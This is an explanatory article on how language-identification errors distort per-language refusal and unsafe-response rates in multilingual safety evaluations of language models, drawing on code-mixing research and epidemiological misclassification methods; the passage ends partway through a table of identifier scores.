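# Language identification errors in multilingual evaluation of language models: mixed-language text, regional languages and mislabelled prompts

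## How a prompt or response is given a language label

Multilingual safety evaluations compare how a language model handles harmful requests in different languages. They usually report one rate per language, such as the percentage of harmful Hindi prompts that the model refused. To calculate that rate, researchers count the refusals among the prompts labelled "Hindi" and divide by the number of prompts with that label. If English prompts are mislabelled as Hindi, the model can appear more or less safe in Hindi relative to English, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

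In language identification, a program or a person decides which language a text is in. This is easy for a page of a French newspaper but harder for chat messages, because they are short and informal and often contain more than one language. An Indian user might type, "Mujhe apne laptop ka password reset karna hai, please help karo" ("I need to reset my laptop's password, please help"). Whether this sentence is labelled Hindi or English depends on the labelling rule.

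### Mixed, borrowed and romanised text

Code-mixing, which many authors call code-switching, is the use of two or more languages in one sentence, message or conversation. *Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual Societies* (2021) uses a narrower definition that counts only switches inside a sentence, while *CodeMixBench* (Yang and Chai, 2025) includes switches over the course of a conversation. The wider definition suits chat, where a user may change language from one message to the next. The mixture of Hindi and English is common enough to have its own name, Hinglish.

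A loanword is a word that one language has taken from another into its own vocabulary. Patro, Samanta and colleagues (2017), in *All that is English may be Hindi*, suggest a rough test based on who uses the word. Only people who know both languages can code-mix, but people who know just one language still use its loanwords. By this test, "film" has become a Hindi word because Hindi speakers who don't know English use it, while "thing" has not. The boundary between code-mixing and borrowing is blurred and changes over time. When Patro and colleagues asked annotators to look again at English words that seemed close to becoming Hindi, the annotators preferred the Hindi tag in 88% of cases.

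Romanised text is written in Latin letters, although its language normally uses another script. Hindi is normally written in Devanagari, for example, but many people type it on an English keyboard. Romanised text can be in a single language. "Hamaare paas poori tarah se svaayatt vaahan hai" is plain Hindi in Latin letters, whereas "Hamare paas fully autonomous vaahan hai", which has the same meaning, is Hinglish. Both examples are from *Challenges and Considerations with Code-Mixed NLP for Multilingual Societies*. Romanised Hindi also has no fixed spelling. In the social media text used by Gupta, Bhogal and Ghosh (2024) in *Multilingual Controlled Generation And Gold-Standard-Agnostic Evaluation of Code-Mixed Sentences*, the word for water occurs 89 times as "pani" and 101 times as "paani".

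The matrix language of a mixed sentence is the one that supplies its grammar, whichever language supplies most of the words.

In this literature, "regional language" usually means a language of one region of a country, often similar to a more widely spoken neighbouring language. One example is Magahi, from eastern India. *MaCmS* (2024), a collection of Magahi social media text, includes Magahi sentences that contain a Hindi adjective. The report on a red-teaming exercise in Singapore, in which people tried to provoke bad answers from models, instead uses the term for every non-English language tested. Below, the term has the first sense except in discussions of the Singapore exercise.

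### How a language identifier works

A language identifier is a program that takes a text and returns a language. Many follow the design of fastText, an open-source text classifier, which Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, set out step by step. The program splits the text into words at the spaces and splits each word into short runs of characters, by default up to six long. During training it has learned a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each run of characters, for each frequent word and for each language. To label a new text, it adds up the vectors within each word and then averages over the words. The result is one vector, e, for the whole text. It compares e with the vector b of every language it covers:

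P(language l | text) = exp(b_l · e) / Σ_k exp(b_k · e)

The product b_l · e is large when the text contains character runs typical of language l. The sum in the denominator runs over all languages k on the program's list, so the probabilities add up to one. The program returns the language with the highest probability.

The languages' scores add up to a fixed total, so a higher score for Hindi leaves less for the others, and a text that is half Hindi and half English cannot score near one for both. *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula assumes each text has exactly one language. The highest-scoring language does not have to be one that appears in the text. *Why Language Detection is Difficult*, a blog post by a developer of a web search engine, warns that an English sentence followed by a German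 one may be labelled Dutch, which resembles both.

Researchers can change the last step so that the program returns several languages. It can return every language whose probability is above a cut-off, but with the cut-off of 0.3 that Burchell and colleagues chose, at most three languages can pass, and sometimes none does. It can instead always return the top two, but then every text in a single language gets a false second label. Labelling each word separately works no better with the usual programs, which learn from whole sentences. Radoła and colleagues found that one widely used identifier gave the correct language a mean probability of 0.98 for sentences and 0.31 for single words.

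A program can recognise only the languages and scripts in its training text. The training data of OpenLID, the identifier that Burchell and colleagues adapted, has no Indian languages in Latin letters. Without romanised Hindi to match against the laptop sentence, such a program is likely to label it as English or another language with similar letter sequences.

### Rules for choosing the label

The simplest way to label a prompt is to choose its language when designing the study. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used a language model to translate 199 harmful English prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and each translation's label is the language requested. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint test by government institutes from several countries, also had native speakers check the translations. A study can set a mixture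 of languages in the same way. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) created Hinglish by keeping the Hindi grammar and function words and replacing a set fraction of the content words, such as nouns and verbs, with English ones. If the laptop sentence had come from a study like that, its label would be "Hinglish".

Text from real users arrives without such a record, so researchers mostly run an identifier on it, though some go by script instead. For Mandarin mixed with English, script works word by word because Chinese characters and Latin letters never overlap, and *Methods for Automatic Matrix Language Determination of Code-Switched Speech* (Iakovenko and Hain, 2024) tagged a corpus of Singaporean speech this way. For Hindi, it works only when people write in Devanagari. The laptop sentence is entirely in Latin letters, so a rule that equates Devanagari with Hindi and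 Latin with English labels it English. A trained program can pick up the same shortcut. *EnTaCs* (2026), a study of Tamil-English text, reports worse results on romanised messages after Tamil-script examples were added to the training data, probably because the model learned to treat the script as the only sign of Tamil.

The dominant-word rule labels a mixed text with the language that supplies most of its words. In the laptop sentence, "mujhe", "apne", "ka", "karna", "hai" and "karo" are Hindi, and "laptop", "password", "reset", "please" and "help" are English, so the label is Hindi by 6 words to 5. Adding "urgently" would produce a tie. But "laptop" and "password" are everyday words in Hindi too, and counting them as loanwords makes the count 8 to 3. Yang and Chai measure balance with the M-index, which for two languages is (1 − Σp²)/Σp², where p is each language's share of the words.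 It runs from 0 for a single language to 1 for an even split. The laptop sentence scores 0.98 on the first count and 0.66 on the second, so how two nouns are classified determines whether it is almost evenly mixed or mainly Hindi.

Some researchers add thresholds to the rule. Patro and colleagues called a tweet Hindi or English only if more than 90% of its words were in that language, and put the rest into mixed categories: mostly Hindi, mostly English, about equal, or a run of one language followed by a run of the other. The laptop sentence falls short of 90% on either count. A label based on the most common language can also leave out much of a text. One message in *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017) has six Hindi words, three Bengali and three English, so "Hindi" would describe half of it.

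Grammar gives a firmer answer for the laptop sentence. Iakovenko and Hain turned the linguistic theory of matrix languages into three tests, and all three point to Hindi here. In one, a lone word surrounded by another language counts as an insertion into that language, and "laptop" stands between the Hindi words "apne" and "ka". Another uses word order, which comes from the matrix language, and this sentence puts its verbs last, as Hindi does. The third uses function words such as auxiliaries, which also come from the matrix language, and the auxiliary here is "hai". The English verbs follow Hindi rules too. Gupta and colleagues explain that Hindi incorporates an English verb by attaching a Hindi verb that carries the inflection, so "he plays" becomes "vaha play karta hai", not "vaha plays hai". "Reset karna" and "help karo" follow the same pattern.

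On other sentences the tests disagree. Iakovenko and Hain give a Mandarin-English example, roughly "but my parents did not sponsor me", which is Mandarin by word count, by lone insertions and by word order, but English by function words, presumably because it opens with the English "but". The tests based on lone words and on function words also left about two thirds of the mixed utterances in the Singaporean corpus undecided. Researchers often define the matrix language by grammar but, because grammar is laborious to check, identify it by counting words, which amounts to the dominant-word rule. *Joining Hands* (2017) does this for Hindi-English tweets. *GupShup* (2021), which presents a set of Hinglish conversations, acknowledges that identifying the matrix language would ideally need a human decision for every sentence. Its working definition made Hindi the matrix language in 45,644 sentences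 and English in 2,934.

Human labellers also need a rule for mixed text. For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), more than eighty volunteers labelled lines of web text in languages they knew. The instructions were to label a mixed line with the language they thought "dominant", but left them to decide whether to judge that by the number of words, the grammar or a general impression. A Hindi speaker would probably label the laptop sentence Hindi, or object that Hinglish is not on the list.

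### Prompt, response or conversation

A language label can apply to a single prompt, a single response or a whole conversation, and published chat collections differ in which they label. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) gives each of its million conversations one automatically detected language. *WildChat* (2024) runs a language identifier on each turn, while *ShareChat* (2025) runs one on each message and then combines the results into figures for conversations. If a user opens in English, asks for something dangerous in Hindi and gets a refusal in English, the refusal will probably count as English when the whole conversation has one label, but as Hindi when each prompt has its own.

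Even when a study fixes the language of its prompts, a model may respond in another language, which can affect the scoring. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of Kazakh prompts, searched the responses for typical refusal phrases in Kazakh, Russian and English. A search in Kazakh alone would have missed any refusal in Russian. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a reply in an unrelated language counts as "unclear", neither a refusal nor an answer.

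### Refusals and unsafe responses

These comparisons often use the refusal rate, which is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer, and the unsafe-response rate, which is the share of responses that a human or automatic judge considers unsafe. Many papers call the unsafe-response rate the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards.

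A model's rate of unsafe responses cannbe worked out from its refusal rate. *IndicSafe* (2026) sorted 60,000 responses from ten models, in 12 Indian and neighbouring languages, into 50.5% safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous, so most were neither refusals nor unsafe. In *KZ-SafetyPrompts*, GPT-4o refused only 25.3% of the prompts about child exploitation, but many of these are in the voice of a child asking for protection, so the low rate is not necessarily a sign of unsafe responses. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) records the two outcomes separately and allows one response to count as both, for instance when a model declines and then supplies useful details anyway. Under the rules of *SomaliBench Eval*, a warning followed by real instructions counts only as compliance. Differences in refusal rate between languages may therefore not be comparable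 across papers, even if every language label is right.

### Wrong labels and arbitrary labels

A label error occurs when the text is in a different language from the one the label states. Radoła and colleagues saw an identifier label "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian, an error any English speaker can correct. A label is arbitrary when no single answer is right and an equally sensible rule would have given a different one. The label "English" for the laptop sentence is arbitrary in this way, and so, to a lesser degree, is "Hindi". More care or a better program reduces label errors but does not remove arbitrary labels, because careful people also disagree about them. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found lines with no dominant language and lines that were validly both Arabic and Egyptian Arabic, and they kept a copy under each label. A safety study could do the same, or report mixed text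 as a separate category.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, studied an automatic evaluator that gives Hindi text higher scores than English text with the same meaning. To compensate, they set a separate pass mark for each language, at the level that half of the material in that language would reach. They then wrapped Hindi content in English sentences. An off-the-shelf identifier labelled 44% of these mixed prompts English, so the lower English pass mark applied to them, and acceptance rose from 50% to 75%. Zhou and colleagues call the 44% mislabelled, but the prompts do contain English, and the label might be defensible by script or by the language of the opening words. It still caused a problem, because the English pass mark had been set on purely English text.

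## What wrong labels do to a comparison of rates

Epidemiologists have long studied how labelling mistakes distort comparisons between groups. They compare disease rates in people recorded as exposed to something, such as a pesticide or a vaccine, with rates in people recorded as unexposed, and some of the records are wrong. The same arithmetic applies when comparing safety across languages, with the language label in place of the exposure record and a refusal or unsafe response in place of the disease.

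### Two languages, with errors unrelated to the outcome

Suppose every prompt is in either language A or language B. The model responds unsafely to a share r_A of the A prompts and a share r_B of the B prompts. The label precision p_A is the share of prompts labelled A that really are in A, and p_B is defined the same way for B. The remaining share of the prompts labelled A, 1 − p_A, is in B.

Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to the outcome: a mislabelled prompt is as likely to get an unsafe response as a correctly labelled prompt in the same language. The observed rates are then

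observed rate for A = p_A · r_A + (1 − p_A) · r_B

observed rate for B = (1 − p_B) · r_A + p_B · r_B

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (p_A + p_B − 1) × (r_A − r_B)

In a constructed example with two languages, 90% of the prompts under each label are labelled correctly and the other 10% belong to the other language. True rates of 30% and 10% then appear as 28% and 12%. The observed gap is 16 points, or 80% of the true 20-point gap.

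The factor p_A + p_B − 1 equals the share of A prompts among those labelled A minus their share among those labelled B. It is positive for any identifier that does better than guessing. Under these conditions, wrong labels shrink a gap but cannot reverse it or create one where the true rates are equal.

Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive the same result for studies of racial disparities that infer each person's race from their name and address. Their condition is that, among people of the same race in the same place, the outcome does not depend on the name. The equivalent condition for language is demanding. Among Hindi prompts, the outcome must not depend on whatever confuses the identifier, such as Latin spelling or English words.

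The formula describes the average over many samples, and in a single small study chance can push the estimate the other way. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) make this point in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, against researchers who assume that their own result must be an underestimate. More data reduces the effect of chance but does not remove the distortion, so a million conversations with these labels would still give an estimate very close to 16 points. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods* that a larger sample brings the estimate closer to the value that the errors produce, which need not be closer to the truth.

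### When one language is much rarer than the other

Precision depends on how common each language is, as well as on the identifier. If π is the share of all texts that are in language A, s is the label recall for A, and f is the share of B texts that the identifier mislabels as A, then

p_A = π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f)

In a hypothetical log of 100,000 messages, 1% are in Swahili and 99% in English. The identifier labels 95% of the Swahili messages correctly and mislabels 0.5% of the English ones as Swahili. The Swahili label therefore covers 950 Swahili messages and 495 English ones, a precision of 66%. If the true unsafe-response rates are 25% for Swahili and 5% for English, the observed rates are about 18% and 5%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 13. The English rate barely changes because the 50 missed Swahili messages are a tiny share of the more than 98,000 messages labelled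 English.

On a test set with equal amounts of Swahili and English, the same identifier would have a precision of 99.5%. A published score on balanced data is therefore a poor guide to precision in a log. In the log, raising recall from 95% to 100% would lift precision only to 67%, whereas halving the share of English that is mislabelled would lift it to 79%. For the same reason, IARC's *Information bias*, a chapter of guidance from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, advises researchers studying a rare exposure to put avoiding false positives ahead of finding every exposed person, and to do the opposite when the exposure is common.

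Twitter used tweets from July 2014 to measure how the mix of languages affects the precision of its language identifier. Of the tweets the identifier labelled English, 99% were in English when the sample kept the natural mix of languages, but only 70% were when the sample had about as many tweets in each small language as in English. The identifier confused English with some smaller languages, such as Dutch, and those errors were negligible in the natural mix only because Dutch tweets were rare.

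The engineers also explained why they could not reweight the balanced set to estimate precision for a rare language. Suppose the set has about 1,500 tweets in each language, and the identifier labels 1,200 of the Slovenian tweets and one of the English tweets as Slovenian. With only one error observed, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.007% to 0.311% of English tweets. Because English was about 500 times as common as Slovenian, the precision of the Slovenian label could be anywhere from 34% to 96%.

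### Mixed text and third languages

The two-language formula no longer applies when some texts belong to neither group. In a hypothetical test, a model responds unsafely to 10% of 1,000 Hindi prompts, 10% of 1,000 English prompts and 40% of 500 prompts that mix the two. If the researchers count the mixed prompts as Hindi, the Hindi rate is 300 out of 1,500, or 20%, against 10% for English. If they count them as English, the English rate is 20% and the Hindi rate is 10%. Researchers could reasonably defend either labelling rule, but both would make one language's unsafe response rate look twice as high as the other's when the model is equally safe in both.

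Plain label errors can have a similar effect once there are three languages. In another constructed case, the unsafe-response rate is 10% in English, 10% in Hindi and 30% in Magahi, which resembles Hindi. The log has 1,000 Hindi messages and 500 Magahi ones, and the identifier labels a random half of the Magahi messages as Hindi. The measured Hindi rate becomes 175 out of 1,250, or 14%. Hindi looks less safe than English, although the errors are unrelated to the outcome within each language and no English message is mislabelled.

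In medical research, Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990) showed in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect* that when exposure has more than two levels, classification errors unrelated to the disease can exaggerate or reverse the estimated effect for the middle levels. They can also make risk seem to fall as exposure rises. The belief that random mislabelling always pulls a result towards zero is a common misconception, according to *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software for such problems.

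### Errors that depend on the outcome

A label error is outcome-dependent if it is more likely when the model refuses, or when it responds unsafely. Such errors can produce a large gap between the measured rates of two languages whose true rates are equal, even with an accurate identifier.

In another constructed example, 200 of 1,000 Hindi conversations and 200 of 1,000 English conversations contain refusals, so the true refusal rate is 20% in both languages. The model writes 100 of its refusals to Hindi prompts in English, and the identifier, which reads the responses, labels those conversations English. That leaves 900 conversations labelled Hindi, with 100 refusals, and 1,100 labelled English, with 300. The measured refusal rates are 11% for Hindi and 27% for English, although 95% of the labels are correct. If the identifier had instead mislabelled 100 Hindi conversations at random, about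 20 of them would have been refusals and both rates would have stayed at about 20%.

Researchers can prevent this by labelling the prompt alone, before the model responds. But labelling errors can depend on the outcome even when the labeller doesn't know it. Van Smeden and colleagues give the example of a survey on family history of a disease, in which people with a strong family history remember it more accurately and are also more likely to fall ill later. Mixing languages could have a similar effect in a multilingual test if it makes a prompt both harder to label and harder for the model to handle safely.

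The mixed prompts from the earlier constructed test show how this works. Suppose the researchers count Hindi and Hinglish together as "Hindi", so the true rates are 20% for Hindi and 10% for English. The identifier labels all the plain Hindi correctly and a random half of the Hinglish as English. Each labelled group then has 1,250 prompts and 200 unsafe responses, so both measured rates are 16%. The precisions are 100% for Hindi and 80% for English, from which the two-language formula would predict an observed gap of 8 points, but the observed gap is zero. The errors were random within Hinglish, but within the merged category the identifier mislabelled a third of the prompts that drew unsafe responses and only an eighth of the others. Van Smeden and colleagues warn that merging categories can have this effect.

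Errors that depend on the outcome can also exaggerate a real gap. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. Group a makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and group b makes up the rest. The true approval rates are 70% for a and 30% for b. An investigator who doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood a and everyone in the poor one b, and so measures rates of 100% and 0%. In a milder version, with some approvals in both neighbourhoods, a true gap of 10 points appears as 46.

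Topic could distort a comparison of refusal rates between languages by affecting both the language label and the chance of refusal. An identifier may label a Hindi message about software as English because it contains many English terms, and a model may rarely refuse questions about software.

The judgement that a response is unsafe is itself a label, and its errors can differ between languages too. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, sets out the arithmetic. If the judge wrongly flags a share α of the safe responses in a group and misses a share β of the unsafe ones, it shifts that group's rate by

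b = α(1 − r) − β·r

where r is the true rate, and it shifts the gap by the difference between the two groups' values of b. Suppose, in a constructed case, that 10% of responses are unsafe in both Hindi and English and that the judge misses a tenth of them in each. If it wrongly flags 8% of safe Hindi responses but 2% of safe English ones, the rates read 16.2% and 10.8%. False alarms matter most when the outcome is rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of the rest roughly doubles the measured rate.

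A scorer with high overall accuracy can still distort a comparison of rates. Crayton tested how six models responded to questions about invented films, cities and scientists under different wordings of the follow-up prompt. The automatic scorer had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the wording. On a matched set of 300 cases, one difference between wordings fell from 9.3 points to 2.3 when a separate language model rated the same responses, and the smaller difference could not be distinguished from zero.

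*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reports a similar problem with Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments that mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. With its labels, toxic comments seemed to get slightly fewer likes, but no such relationship was detectable with human labels.

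### Checking a sample by hand

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies that classified text automatically. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for classification errors. Correction usually starts with a hand-labelled sample.

For a language comparison, researchers can estimate p_A and p_B by having speakers of both languages read a random sample of the texts under each label. If they sample refusals and other responses separately, they can also see whether the errors depend on the outcome. In the constructed refusal example, readers would find that a third of the refusals labelled English answered Hindi prompts, and that all other conversations labelled English were in English.

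The sample has to come from the data under study. For one prompt wording, Crayton's scorer had a precision of 67% in a sample that deliberately included many hard cases and 96% in a balanced sample. The Twitter engineers pointed out that a sample drawn to check one version of an identifier does not give the precision of the next version, because the new version picks out texts that nobody has read. They also suspected that German speakers who were shown only tweets that were probably German tended to accept borderline cases.

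Labelling errors are hard to find by hand when a language is rare. In the constructed Swahili log, someone who read 200 of the messages labelled Swahili would estimate the label's precision at 66%, give or take 7 points. But only about one in 2,000 messages labelled English is really Swahili, so a sample of 500 of those would probably contain no Swahili. Missing these messages does little harm if they resemble the correctly labelled ones. If all 50 of them had drawn unsafe responses, while the 950 correctly labelled ones kept their rate of 25%, the true Swahili rate would be 29%, and a sample without any of the 50 could not reveal the difference.

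### Solving for the true rates

With estimates of both precisions, a researcher can run the two equations backwards. Writing o_A and o_B for the observed rates,

r_A = (p_B · o_A − (1 − p_A) · o_B) / (p_A + p_B − 1)

r_B = (p_A · o_B − (1 − p_B) · o_A) / (p_A + p_B − 1)

Applying these equations to the unrounded figures from the Swahili log gives 25% and 5%. In *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues (2018) solve an equivalent pair of equations for studies that compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The solution is exact only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome and there is no third group.

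When errors do depend on the outcome, the correction has to treat each outcome separately. IARC gives a formula for this, which for languages becomes

true number in A = (number labelled A − N·f) / (s − f)

Here N is the number of texts with a given outcome, and s and f are the recall and the false-positive rate among those texts. In the refusal example, the identifier labels 100 of the 400 refusals as Hindi. Its recall on Hindi refusals is 0.5, so the true number is 100/0.5, or 200. It correctly labels all 800 Hindi conversations without a refusal. The corrected refusal rate is therefore 200 out of 1,000 in both languages, which matches the true rate.

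A researcher who did not measure recall separately for each outcome would use the overall recall for Hindi, 90%, for both. The corrected refusal rates would then be 11% for Hindi and 29% for English, a wider gap than the uncorrected one.

The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small or when false positives make up most of a group. In the Swahili log, 1,445 of the 100,000 messages are labelled Swahili. If a researcher estimated the false-positive rate as 1.4% instead of 0.5%, the formula would give 48 Swahili messages instead of 1,000, and at 1.5% it would give a negative number.

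IARC shows the same thing with a real study of opium use and head and neck cancer. The odds of reporting opium use were 5.33 times as high among patients as among the comparison group. Correcting for misreporting with error rates from a separate validation study raised this ratio to 7.19. When IARC repeated the correction with error rates at the limits of their uncertainty ranges, the ratio ranged from 1.87 to more than 1,300. The extreme values arose because one assumed error rate implied that almost everyone in the comparison group who reported using opium had not used it.

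Correcting a comparison with error rates measured on a different one can also give the wrong result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of the same form for a language model that grades other models' responses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the effect of measuring the judge's error rates on one model's responses and applying them to another's. On a set of biology questions, the judge graded one model much more accurately than the other, and a comparison corrected with the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence. By the same reasoning, researchers should not use error rates measured on Hindi and English to correct a comparison of Tamil and English.

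Even a valid correction adds no evidence about which language is less safe. If the precisions are known and the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the correction divides both the gap and its margin of error by the same factor. An observed gap of 13 points, plus or minus 3, becomes 20 plus or minus 4.6. Greenland and Gustafson (2006), in *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty*, make this point about exposure errors in epidemiology. Uncertainty about the error rates widens the margin further. When Crayton corrected one comparison using 48 checked responses for each prompt wording, the corrected difference was 3 points, with a range from −15 to +20, which is too wide to be useful.

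Instead of giving each text a single label, researchers can count it partly towards each language, in proportion to the identifier's probabilities. In the first lending example, counting each applicant from the rich neighbourhood as 70% a and 30% b, and the reverse for the poor one, recovers the true gap of 40 points. In the milder version, the same method gives a gap of 18 points. This is closer than 46 to the true gap of 10, but it is still wrong because approval there depends on group as well as neighbourhood.

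The probabilities must also be accurate, meaning that 70% of the texts scored 0.7 for Hindi are in Hindi. This requirement has no clear meaning for mixed text, because a score of 0.5 may come from a text that is equally likely to be in either language or from one that is half in each.

### When the error rate is unknown

Without a hand-checked sample, researchers can assume an upper limit on the errors and calculate how far the true gap could be from the observed one. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) does this for economic studies that compare changes over time in two groups. A higher limit gives a wider range of possible effects.

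The width of the range depends heavily on whether the labelling errors could be related to the outcome. Suppose a model refuses 150 of 1,000 prompts labelled Hindi and 200 of 1,000 labelled English, and at most 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to whether the model refuses, the observed gap of 5 percentage points is at least 90% of the true gap, so the true refusal rate is between 5 and 5.6 percentage points higher for English prompts.

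If the errors can follow any pattern, the 50 wrong labels in the English group could all be on Hindi prompts that the model refused, and the 50 in the Hindi group could all be on English prompts that it did not refuse. The true refusal rates would then be 20% for Hindi and 15% for English, the reverse of what the study found. At the other extreme, they would be 10% for Hindi and 25% for English. A 5% error rate can therefore be almost harmless or enough to reverse the result, depending on what pattern the errors are assumed to follow, and papers seldom state that assumption.

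A less extreme approach is to repeat the correction many times, drawing the error rates each time from a range the researchers consider plausible. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* did this under three sets of assumptions. In one, the errors were unrelated to health, and in the other two they were related to it in different ways. The results are only as reliable as the chosen ranges, and a range taken from tests on clean text would be too low for chat.

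### Recomputing under several labelling rules

When the choice of label is arbitrary, checking by hand cannot show which label is right, but researchers can calculate the result under each reasonable labelling rule and report them all. Epidemiologists do something similar, which they call "vibration of effects". *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty* recomputes an association under many choices of analysis and measurement.

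The table applies five rules to the constructed test with 500 mixed prompts. For the dominant-word rule, the assumed split is 350 prompts with mostly Hindi words and 150 with mostly English words, and the assumed unsafe-response rate is 40% in both groups.

| Treatment of the mixed prompts | Hindi, unsafe | English, unsafe | Hindi minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filed under Hindi | 20.0% | 10.0% | +10.0 points |
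| Dominant-word rule | 17.8% | 13.9% | +3.9 points |
| Half counted in each language | 16.0% | 16.0% | 0 |
| All filed under English | 10.0% | 20.0% | −10.0 points |
| Reported separately, at 40% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

Only the last row shows where the unsafe responses are. Counting each mixed prompt as half a prompt in each language also gives a gap of zero, but it makes both languages look less safe than they are and hides the mixed prompts.

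If the gap in rates between languages is similar under every labelling rule, the choice of rule does not explain it. The gap could still be wrong, because the rules can share an error. For example, a script-based rule and an identifier trained without romanised Hindi would probably both label romanised Hindi as English, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the gap is correct. If the results differ between rules, their spread is not a margin of error around a true value. The researcher has to decide what the study should measure, for example whether people who write Hinglish count as Hindi users.

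### Confounding and measurement error

Epidemiologists distinguish misclassification from confounding, though papers on multilingual safety sometimes call label problems "confounds". The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* treats misclassification as a form of information bias, separate from confounding and selection bias.

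A wrong label is a measurement error, whereas confounding can occur even when every label is correct. If Hindi speakers ask a model mostly about medicine and English speakers mostly about software, the refusal rates may differ because of the topics. Researchers can address this by comparing prompts on the same topic or giving the model the same prompts in both languages, but a better identifier would not help. Selection bias arises when the data leave out certain texts. For instance, researchers who discard every message that the identifier is unsure about lose much of the mixed and romanised text.

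These problems can bias a ratio in opposite directions. In the opium study, allowing for differences between the patients and the comparison group lowered the ratio from 5.33 to 3.76, while correcting the misreporting alone raised it to 7.19. IARC's approximate correction for both gave 5.07, which is close to the original figure only because the two adjustments happened to nearly cancel.

Neither term quite fits an arbitrary label. Van Smeden and colleagues define measurement error as a departure from an agreed underlying reality, and they note that some things, such as complex diseases, may have no such reality. Mixing can still be a confounder in the ordinary sense. If a study tests whether Hindi itself makes a model less safe, and the texts labelled Hindi contain more mixing than those labelled English, mixing is an alternative explanation for the gap in safety.

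Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) use "confounds" in another sense in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, to say that the jailbreak success rate combines several causes of failure, such as a weak model, a hard prompt and a difficult language, in one number. "Conflates" would be clearer, since the prompts were translations whose language was known from the start.

Of the 61 model configurations they tested, 22 failed most often in English. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the true failure rate is higher in the less common language, or dismiss the opposite result as an effect of wrong labels.

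Wrong language labels can also leave confounding in place when a study adjusts for language. In a hypothetical comparison, models X and Y are equally safe: each responds unsafely to 20% of Hindi prompts and 5% of English ones. X receives 800 Hindi prompts and 200 English ones, and Y the reverse, so their overall unsafe response rates are 17% and 8%. With correct labels, comparing the models within each language would remove this 9-point difference. But if a random fifth of the labels in each language are wrong, X's rate is still 6.6 points higher than Y's, both among prompts labelled Hindi and among those labelled English.

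In *On the Nondifferential Misclassification*, Ogburn and VanderWeele prove that adjusting for a mislabelled two-valued confounder gives a result between the unadjusted figure and the true one, as it does here. They also give counterexamples in which the effect changes direction between the two groups. A comparison of models X and Y would be such a case if X were safer than Y in English but less safe in Hindi.

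## Tests of language identifiers on informal and mixed text

To correct a comparison for label errors, researchers need to know how often their language identifier is right on text like theirs. Published tests give a first estimate by measuring how often identifiers agree with human labels. In these tests, identifiers do very well on clean text in one language, less well on tweets and web pages, and badly on text that mixes languages.

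### Tweets and web pages

*DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight identifiers on five collections of single-language texts. Two collections, FLORES-200 and SMOL, are professional translations. The others are children's stories, sentences that volunteers read aloud for a speech project, and tweets. The scores are F1 out of 100, averaged so that every language counts equally.

GlotLID, a fastText-style program that covers about 2,000 languages, scored 93.3 on FLORES-200, 71.8 on the tweets and 64.6 on SMOL. ConLID, which has a similar design and range, scored 94.1, 59.2 and 61.6. Ojo and colleagues attribute these drops to noisy, informal text, but that does not fit SMOL, which is professionally translated. Much of the drop on SMOL comes from languages that the programs do not cover, on which they always score zero. When only covered languages were counted, GlotLID's score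 rose to 87.1 on SMOL but stayed at 71.8 on the tweets, so missing languages do not explain its drop on the tweets.

The ranking also changed with the text. ConLID came first on FLORES-200 but second to last on the tweets. langid.py, which dates from 2012 and covers only 97 languages, scored highest on the tweets, with 77.4. A researcher who picks an identifier for chat by its score on clean translations could easily end up with one of the worst.

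CommonLID, the web text that volunteers labelled by dominant language, has 373,230 lines in 109 languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran eight identifiers on it and on five other test sets. The table gives each identifier's average F1 scores over the languages it covers, so the identifiers are not all scored on the same languages.

| Identifier | CommonLID languages covered | Clean translations (FLORES+) | Social media | CommonLID |
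|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 79.3 |
| fastText (NLLB version) | 74 | 92.2 | 84.9 | 72.6 |
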